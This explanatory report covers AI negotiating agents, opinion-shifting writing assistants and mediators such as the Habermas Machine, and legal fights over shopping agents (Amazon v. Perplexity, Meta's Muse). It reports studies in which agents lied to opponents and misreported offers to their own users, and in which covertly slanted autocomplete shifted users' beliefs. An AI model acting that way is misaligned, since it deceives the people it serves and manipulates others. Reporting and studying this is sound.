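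However, Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be chance, and there was no clear gain in two games where the sides had to divide several kinds of goods. Agents with a user also misinformed or unfairly pressured the other side about twice as often as agents without one. In 14.3% of games they treated their own user similarly, for example by misreporting an offer. Neither behavior was associated with better deals.

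### Against people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from business-school negotiation courses to rank 13 models and to test one of them, GPT-5, against trained students. When they negotiated only the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%. This is almost exactly the unequal split in the example, so a person who bargains alone against a good agent could plausibly lose that much.

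The students did better in a job negotiation with several terms, which they began just after being coached on how to trade one issue for another. They took 53.8% of the surplus, which was not significantly different from half. That result comes from only 40 sessions, compared with 68 for the property sale, so the test could have missed a modest advantage for either side.

*PieArena* also tested an add-on that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. It helped the weaker models most. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th place to 7th in negotiations with several issues, while the strongest models gained little. This benefits anyone with a weaker model, because an add-on costs much less to build than a new model.

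Lying may also give a negotiating agent an advantage. Another AI model judged how often each negotiator lied, and the rates varied widely. Grok 4's was about 11%, for example, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 40%. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the surplus, by about two percentage points for a typical difference in lying. Pan and colleagues found no such link, but their measure also included confusion and invented actions, which are unlikely to help a negotiator. If lying does help, a firm that insists on an honest agent will give up a little money on each deal.

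### Can AI enlarge the surplus?

The most encouraging evidence comes from a game in which good offers helped everyone. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colours, so a well-chosen swap could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash: an adviser that suggested a move, a coach that commented on the player's own idea, or a delegate that acted for the player. Players could also ignore the help and act alone.

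More people preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. Although the AI made better proposals than people did in all three games, players with the adviser or the coach often changed or ignored its proposals. The delegates also raised the surplus of players who acted alone by 21.6%, because those players received better offers. The direct benefit to the people who delegated was less certain.

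To get a good trade in the chip game, a strong agent has to find one that somebody else will accept. In haggling over the price of a used bike, by contrast, one side's gain is the other's loss. Many business deals are more like the chip game, because the parties care to different degrees about price, quality and timing.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested an AI system that worked for both sides. In their role-play, a buyer believes an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. In each of the 164 disputes, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some disputes had a mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

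With the AI mediator, 47% of disputes ended without a deal, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could be due to chance. The AI mediator's messages did reduce the sellers' expressions of anger, fear and sadness. It also proposed trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides had very different priorities, it seemed to produce larger joint gains than the human mediators did, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. The human mediators were untrained, and professionals might well have done better.

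None of this shows that a mediator can raise the surplus by a quarter, as in the example, and there may not always be room to. In one *PieArena* exercise, pairs of business students achieved 87% of the largest possible surplus without any help, so a perfect mediator could have added about 14%. The same increase would raise the example's surplus from 40 to just under 46, and the buyer's 40% would be worth about 18, still less than 20.

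People have much more to gain from mediation when they would otherwise fail to agree, as about half of the sellers in the jersey dispute did. A buyer who gets 16 instead of nothing gains a lot, even if the seller has the better agent. Mediation seems more likely to compensate the weaker side by producing deals that would otherwise have failed than by improving deals that trained negotiators would have reached anyway.

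A mediator can propose good trades only if it knows what each side wants, and AI systems may be good at finding out. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had an AI system or a professional mediator interview 38 students before an imaginary dispute between roommates. The AI system's estimates of the students' preferences had 36% less error than the professional's. The same knowledge would help a mediator's owner favour one side, which is why some designs for neutral mediators try to limit what an owner can see or change.

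### What happens when everyone can rent the same agent

The advantage from a better model is probably temporary in most commercial markets. Companies sell access to their best models to almost anyone who pays, so a buyer who loses to a stronger agent can rent the same model. In Project Deal's mixed markets, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, though the items traded were not always the same.

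Matching the other side's better agent can waste money. Suppose a buyer and a seller would split a surplus of 40 evenly, and a better agent costs 3 to rent and moves 4 of the surplus to the side using it. If only the seller rents it, she ends up with 21 instead of 20, and the buyer with 16. The buyer then does better by renting it too, which restores the even split but leaves each side with 17 after paying for the agent. This resembles an arms race on a small scale, in which the model company collects the money. The race ends once both sides have the best model, because neither gains by spending more. And the money is not all wasted if the better model also avoids bad contracts or finds better trades.

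Renting the same model still doesn't remove every difference. All the agents in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, and some did far better than others. Pan and colleagues found that the side with an active user had an advantage even when both sides had the same model. These advantages come from testing instructions, training a model privately and following the deal closely. A retailer with thousands of suppliers can do all of these and learn from each negotiation, but someone selling one bike can't unless her agent's provider does the work for her.

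The other side's alternatives also limit what the better-prepared side can take. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes markets in which an agent must win a trading partner as well as a good price, because that partner can drop the deal for a better one elsewhere. If another seller offers the same item for 82, the buyer has no reason to pay 84, however good the first seller's agent is. Bargaining skill therefore matters most when the weaker side has few alternatives, as a supplier with one large customer does.

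The evidence so far suggests that a stronger agent provides a real advantage, which money and effort can often remove. We know little about how long the advantage lasts, because the competition consisted of single encounters and Project Deal lasted only a week. Nobody has followed the same buyers and sellers for a year to see whether the losing side notices, upgrades its agent or takes its business elsewhere.

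If both sides rent their agents from one company, that company gains a different kind of advantage, because it may be able to see that the seller would accept 60 and the buyer would pay 100, and it can decide who gets its best model. A government can also interfere with access, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Shoppers may accept this risk to get cheaper shoes, but a foreign ministry that wants AI advisers for its diplomacy would have good reason not to rent them from a company under a rival's control.

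## How writing assistants and AI-drafted group statements shift opinion

An AI system that helps people write can affect what they say they want, and sometimes what they believe. It can do this by suggesting words to one writer, as email autocomplete does, or by drafting a group's statement from opinions its members submit. Experiments have found effects from both, but it is less clear whether a firm or a government could use them to steer a whole population.

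### Suggestions with a hidden slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For about half of these assisted writers, the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media was good for society, and for the others, that it was bad.

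This took very little work, and the researchers didn't have to retrain the model. A hidden line at the start of the text was usually enough. But when a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model tended to follow the writer, so the researchers added a second hidden line just before the writer's latest sentence.

Judges then read the posts sentence by sentence. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as people without one to argue for the side it favoured. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the assistant that praised social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

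Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. The fastest writers were the most affected, but the assistant also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Few noticed the slant. Even when the suggestions opposed the writer's view, only 30% of writers found them unbalanced.

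The researchers chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, and they didn't ask for people's opinions until after the writing task. A follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, published in March 2026, fixed the second problem. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the follow-up's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

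In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some with an AI assistant that favoured it. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Only those who wrote with a slanted assistant changed their views, moving towards its side.

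About 30% of the assisted writers in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, but their attitudes shifted too. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers replayed writing sessions to 19 people, asked what they had been thinking, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often stopped to judge a suggestion before working out their own idea, and then developed the topic it had raised. Finished essays were more likely to cover topics the assistant had brought up, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

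In the second Cornell experiment, warning people about the slant, either before or immediately after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that warnings did reduce the influence of a biased AI system on people who were classifying tissue samples. One possible reason for the difference is that people who doubt the AI can look at a tissue sample again, but they can't check an opinion about the death penalty that way.

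### Assistants that nobody slanted

Ordinary assistants also change how a writer comes across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the writer could edit it to reflect their opinion. Writers edited only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

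More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They also made writers seem friendlier, less angry and better educated. The distortions were roughly half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph.

Most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views look more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so didn't change how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't work either. The researchers cut the exaggeration by more than half by having the model write several drafts and automatically choosing the one likely to distort the writer's position least. But writers then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, compared with 59%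 without this step. A company that made its assistant more faithful might therefore lose customers.

The distortions also affected readers. In a further test with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more than human-written ones, again on a 100-point scale. The gap was 2.9 points for the paragraphs where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed little.

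AI can also make people sound less opinionated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which people wrote about whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those who wrote without one. The British writers had already given the model a position it could exaggerate, but a model may stay neutral when it has to guess the writer's view.

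### A machine that drafts for a group

The best-known attempt to use AI for group opinion is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. It works as follows:

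1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as if counting votes, and shows the group the statements that do best. The members then rank these themselves, and the same counting rule picks a winner.
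5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group votes again.

The counting rule matters because many of the candidate statements are similar. Suppose three of five people want to lower the voting age, and the model writes three nearly identical statements in favour and one against. If each supporter has a different favourite, counting first choices gives each supportive statement one vote, and the opposing statement wins with two. The machine's rule instead compares statements in pairs. Each supportive statement beats the opposing one by three votes to two, so a supportive statement wins.

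To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator, who earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals and had only brief training, so they were a fairly weak comparison. Participants also preferred the statement revised after the criticism stage to the original about two-thirds of the time.

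Group members' opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. If one person in a group of five switches to the majority, the score rises by 40, so the average gain equals one person switching in one of every five groups. In a separate test where people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't increase.

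The machine's statements also reflected minority views. By the researchers' estimate, minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers looked for signs that slanted statements had caused such shifts and found none. But this part of the study was exploratory, and the assembly had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine.

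### Does the group really agree?

Critics usually object that the machine finds wording people will accept, which may not be the same as agreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) doesn't dispute the results but argues that they fit two explanations. Participants may have thought through each other's reasons, or the machine may have found a phrase vague enough to satisfy everyone. Approval ratings can't distinguish between the two. The comparison with people who only read each other's opinions makes it less likely that clever wording was the only effect, since some participants changed their stated positions, but it doesn't show why they changed them.

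Other critics question what these systems aim for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data, the target and the counting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the same system could highlight disagreements if its operator changed the prompt.

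The machine's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the second model may predict some people's preferences less accurately, for example those of people who write in non-standard English. Those people would then have less influence over which statements the group sees. The developers suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. They also worry that statements written for very large groups could be bland, or impossible for anyone to check against a thousand opinions.

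No independent team appears to have repeated the 2024 experiments. The closest later test, also from Google DeepMind, had less favourable results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide real donations among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes, usually with an AI facilitator in the chat. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, though most groups agreed closely anyway and had little room to improve. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although each person's share of the conversation hardly changed.

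The facilitators also changed where the money went. With one type, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator did, though nobody had told the facilitator to do this. The transcripts suggest that facilitators repeated the divisions people proposed, including unusual ones, and so made them seem more reasonable. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the size of the effect needs confirmation. But repeating proposals is a plausible way for a mediator to steer a group without saying anything false or taking a side.

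### What the owner of the slant could gain

A company could have its writing assistant suggest arguments against a law that would hurt the company, and some users would adopt those arguments as their own. Their posts and letters would then persuade other people, who would see the names of real citizens and no sign of the company. A regulator would find this harder to notice than an advertising campaign, especially if the assistant slanted its suggestions on only one subject.

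A government could order a company to do the same. Models from different countries already answer some political questions differently. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The department promotes American AI, so it has an interest in that result, but academic work has found a similar pattern. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models more often refused to answer, and the answers they gave were shorter and less accurate.

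These differences may be confined to subjects that the Chinese government cares about. On the British political questions that Röttger and colleagues used, DeepSeek distorted writers' views about as much as Claude and ChatGPT did, and in the same directions. But that study measured how writers came across and wasn't designed to detect propaganda.

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". The United States regulates more narrowly, through government purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the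 White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

The hidden instructions that Jakesch and colleagues used would presumably break such a contract. The charity facilitator probably would not, because nobody intended its effect. The order also covers only what the government buys, so a company could meet its terms and still sell a slanted assistant to everyone else. Somebody also has to decide what counts as neutral, and a government that can cancel a contract over a model's politics has some power to set those politics, even if it says it wants to remove them.

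### From half a point to a national population

Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and 2026 autocomplete experiments, thinks the effects could decide an election. "You only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania," he told Science News in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That number is plausible for a very close race, but the experiments didn't measure votes. About seven million Pennsylvanians voted in 2024. If 5% of them, or 350,000 people, wrote about a decisive issue with the same slanted assistant, one in every 17 or 18 would have to change their vote to reach 20,000. A half-point shift on fracking might change the votes of a few undecided people, but probably not of most people, who choose a candidate for many reasons.

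We also don't know whether the shift lasts. The 2026 experiments measured attitudes soon after participants finished writing, and a person who argues with a colleague the next day may shift back. Repeated exposure could instead make the effect larger. Participants also had to write about an assigned topic, whereas most people use writing assistants for emails and reports unrelated to political issues such as fracking.

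Competition between assistants offers some protection. If one company's assistant favours fracking and another's opposes it, their effects may partly cancel out, and someone who uses both may notice the difference. Competition doesn't protect against distortions that all the assistants share, so a writer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude will still seem more confident and more extreme than they are. But a shared distortion gives no company or country an advantage over the others.

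The protection is weakest where one authority controls every available assistant. A government that licenses all the models its citizens can use could slant them in the same direction for years, and people would have little to compare them with. This would mainly give it power over its own population. To steer opinion in another country, it would need many people there to choose its assistant for political writing, and it would have to hide the slant from researchers who can put the same questions to several models. Other governments could restrict foreign assistants as a defensive step, like Russia's payment network.

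Steering a small group could be easier and more valuable. A city council that uses an AI mediator to settle its budget would normally use only one, so its members would have no other version to compare its draft with. With a system like the Habermas Machine, they also wouldn't talk to each other and would depend on the machine to learn what their colleagues think. On a budget of $100 million, a shift of 5.5 percentage points is worth $5.5 million, and the mediator's owner would need to influence only a dozen people to get it.

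## Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

A company can steer people's purchases only if its assistant can access online stores. Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep other companies' assistants out of its store. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its user. An appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, and less than seven weeks later Amazon blocked Muse, a popular new assistant from Meta. The companies disagree about whether an assistant needs the store's permission as well as the shopper's.

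### How Comet shops

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a shopper asks the Assistant to find running shoes on Amazon, it takes a screenshot of the Amazon page in her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out the next step, such as selecting her size, and send back an instruction. The Assistant carries it out in her browser, Amazon sends the browser a new page, and the cycle repeats.

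Amazon's servers therefore communicate only with the shopper's browser, which is signed in to her account. But Perplexity receives pictures of what she sees, and it chooses each step, so it can observe the purchase and could steer it.

A website can usually identify a visiting program from a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet browser to send one that showed when its AI assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block the assistant. Perplexity declined, according to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. It later tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but neither kept Comet out.

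### The injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. A victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

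On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which Facebook had won against a company that kept using its site after a cease-and-desist letter. She reasoned that a customer's permission was not enough to give Perplexity access once Amazon had refused.

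The order never took effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*). At the appeal hearing in June, one judge worried about the unintended consequences of applying a decades-old computer fraud law to AI agents.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction. They first considered whether Perplexity had entered at all, whereas Judge Chesney had asked whether Amazon had authorized it to enter.

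The Supreme Court held in 2021 that accessing a computer means entering the system or a part of it. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the judges applied this to Comet and reasoned that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system directly, because only the shopper's browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's own servers exchange data only with the shopper's computer.

Amazon replied that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers send it instructions even in password-protected areas such as the checkout. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a saved address. The judges decided that the law applies to people, that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the shopper was the person using it to enter Amazon's system.

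The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had illegally accessed Amazon's computers, its customers might also be criminals for helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended this. The Californian claim failed for the same reason. Californian law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person gained access or caused it.

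*Power Ventures* did not change their minds. The court in that case mostly discussed authorization and assumed that Power Ventures had gained access. The company's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it. The judges found only limited evidence of a security risk, and concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

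Civil-liberties groups welcomed the decision. EFF, a digital-rights group whose technical description of Comet the judges praised, accused large companies of using the CFAA to bully small developers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University thought the ruling would also protect journalists and researchers who study online platforms. With shoppers' consent, researchers could, for example, use their accounts to look for steering.

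The judges' test depends heavily on the route that data takes. Suppose another company makes the same choices for the shopper as Perplexity but loads Amazon's pages on its own servers. Under this reasoning, it might be breaking the law while Perplexity is not, though both have the same influence over which shoes she buys. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

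Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, predicts that courts will now closely examine what each agent's maker does to help its users. A maker that does enough will count as the one acting, but nobody knows how much is enough. Goldman expects inconsistent decisions and high legal costs, which would hurt a company of Perplexity's size more than one of Meta's.

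### The limits of the ruling

The judges decided only what "access" means under two laws, for this agent and on the evidence so far. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result might be different for an agent with more autonomy or a developer with more control over its agent. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. Because this was an appeal over a temporary order, the case went back to the lower court.

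The judges mentioned other claims that Amazon could still make, and confirmed in a footnote that it can regulate access to its site through its terms of service. Wilson Sonsini suggests that a website could also sue an agent's maker for interfering with its property or its contracts.

Amazon first tried to overturn the ruling by asking the full Ninth Circuit, on 18 August, to rehear the case, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

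*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Proof that those servers contacted Amazon's directly could revive the hacking claim, because the judges' reasoning depended on there being no direct contact.

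### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta released Muse in the United States in September 2026. It is a personal agent that checks email, manages calendars, books reservations and shops. By October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that shopping is its most common use.

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the terms Amazon's customers had agreed to.

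Amazon gave several reasons:

- Meta had never told it that Muse would use the store.
- Muse didn't identify itself while browsing.
- It appeared to capture and store customers' login details.
- It scraped data from their accounts.
- It bypassed Amazon's personalised pages, so it showed people products that ignored their shopping history.

Amazon's spokesperson also compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app sells many restaurants' meals to the public under its own name, whereas Muse visits a shop for one customer who already has an account there. In that respect Muse is more like a friend sent out with a shopping list, although it does this for 10 million people and reports to Meta.

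Meta had addressed the worry about login details when it launched Muse, saying that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because these go into secure storage and Muse can use them without seeing them. Amazon and Meta could both be right, because Meta's systems may store a password that the AI model never sees. The customer's risk would then depend on how well Meta protects its storage.

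TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If that is correct, the August ruling may protect Meta less than it protects Perplexity, because Meta's own computers would be contacting Amazon's. Amazon could then cite *Power Ventures*, a case Meta won when it was called Facebook.

Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot. In China, several large apps similarly refused to work with an AI agent built into a phone.

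### Do large platforms have to resist agents?

Jianghao Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superplatforms Have to Attack AI Agents* that companies like Amazon have little choice but to attack AI agents. These companies make money from people's attention, much of it by selling advertisements, and an agent can shop while ignoring advertisements. The agent's owner can also collect the data about what customers want, and becomes the new gatekeeper if people start every purchase with the agent. Lin and colleagues predict these attacks but don't recommend them.

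Amazon fits the argument well, since its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). Advertising probably makes up a larger share of its profit, because an advertisement costs much less to deliver than a parcel.

Morgan Stanley predicted in 2025 that agents could handle 10 to 20% of American online shopping by 2030. If Amazon lost the same share of its current advertising revenue, it would lose about $7 billion to $14 billion a year. This crude estimate is probably too high, because some of that shopping would go through Amazon's own assistant, which can still show advertisements, and some of Amazon's advertising is outside its American store.

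Amazon also has reason to worry about a new gatekeeper. Zuckerberg has told analysts that he wants to build a very large network of Muses as quickly as possible. Amazon could come to depend on Muse much as airlines depended on their rivals' booking systems. But Amazon is in a much stronger position than those airlines were, because it has its own assistant. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that more than 400 million people used Alexa for Shopping in a year. That is about forty times the number who had set up Muse by October, though the two figures count different things.

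Alexa for Shopping gives Amazon a reason to exclude competing assistants even if they are safe. Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, because it knows how its own assistant handles passwords and can't inspect Meta's. But it has applied a looser standard to itself. Its "Buy for Me" feature buys goods from other companies' websites, and in January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking.

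The best evidence about Amazon's motives comes from its talks with Meta. By late November the two companies had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store. Herrera's sources said the two major issues were search results and advertising. They also said Amazon executives worried about the quality of the results Muse would show and about losing their relationship with customers. If security were the main obstacle, passwords and identification would probably dominate the talks. But those issues may be easier to settle, and the companies were also discussing how Muse would connect.

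Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has publicly played down the threat. In October he said that few customers bought through outside agents, because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". That may be true, but Amazon's own blocks are part of the reason, since an agent is less convenient if it can't access the largest shop.

Other companies have welcomed agents. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, which provides the software for many smaller online shops, gave Muse access while Amazon was blocking it. Shopify earns most of its money from subscriptions and services such as payment processing, so it has less to lose if nobody looks at the page. This supports a narrower form of the argument, that a platform's resistance depends on how much of its income comes from attention.

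Walmart fits Lin and colleagues' argument less easily. It also sells advertising, but in October 2025 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to let people buy its goods through ChatGPT. A retailer trying to catch up with Amazon may care more about winning new customers than about protecting the advertisements it shows to existing ones. The pressure to resist AI shopping tools therefore seems strongest for a company that is already ahead.

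Even Amazon doesn't seem compelled to resist forever. Jassy said in November that it might admit outside agents if they provided a "fair exchange of value". Meta could, for example, pay for each sale or agree to show some of Amazon's advertisements. Meta would then enter by a route Amazon had helped design, which resembles the forced pathway that FBT Gibbons expected to matter most. An agent that had agreed to show a shop's advertisements would also serve the shopper's interests less faithfully.

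A deal between Amazon and Meta might do little for Perplexity. Meta has millions of users to offer and the resources for long negotiations, and any agreement would probably need the approval of both chief executives. Amazon could still block a small developer's agent over the same security concerns it had just resolved with Meta. Shared commerce protocols might give small developers a standard way to get access, provided that shops accept every agent that follows them.

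So far Meta has responded to the block by negotiating, and the contest has not become a cycle of escalation. Meta and Amazon are also business partners, and each probably expects to gain more from a deal than from a longer fight. They have not reached a deal, though, and the talks could fail.

### What Amazon can still do

The August ruling greatly weakens one way for websites in the Ninth Circuit to exclude agents that run in the shopper's own browser. If the injunction had survived, a website could have sent an agent's maker a letter and then treated further visits as hacking, which can be a crime. That threat might have been enough to scare off a small company without a lawsuit.

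However, the judges didn't order Amazon to serve anybody's agent, and Amazon didn't need a court's permission to block Muse. Amazon does have to recognise an agent to block it, which is why the companies argue so much about identification. An agent that identifies itself helps a shop to investigate fraud, but also makes it easy for the shop to turn away a competitor. The August ruling doesn't require agents to identify themselves or limit the reasons for which a dominant shop may refuse them. Lawmakers could do both, which could help shops to investigate fraud without making it as easy for them to exclude competitors.

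Amazon may be able to get much of what it wanted from the hacking law by enforcing contracts. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public information from LinkedIn was probably not hacking. LinkedIn then sued successfully over its user agreement, as Ropes & Gray recount. In 2022 hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. Perplexity could defeat the hacking claim and still have to stop accessing Amazon's store.

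The lower court found that hiQ had itself broken LinkedIn's agreement, partly by using fake profiles. By contrast, the people who shop on Amazon with Comet are real customers using their own accounts, which may help Perplexity. Amazon may therefore have to show that Perplexity also accepted the terms, or wrongly led customers to break them.

Customers have clearly accepted Amazon's terms, and the judges decided that customers are the ones who access the store. Amazon is unlikely to sue its customers, but it could threaten to close their accounts. A shopper with years of orders and a Prime subscription might then give up her agent, even though the court's decision lets her use it.

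## The Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

In China, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, built an AI agent into a phone's operating system, where it could use other companies' apps much as the phone's owner does. Several of the largest apps blocked it within days. ByteDance tried again in September 2026, this time giving developers a month to refuse access. Developers refused it for more than 150 apps.

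### A phone that presses its own buttons

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a prototype phone costing 3,499 yuan (about $500). Its assistant runs on Doubao, ByteDance's AI model. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes an official video in which the assistant booked restaurants and compared prices across shopping apps. The shopping apps included Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, which all compete with ByteDance's shopping business.

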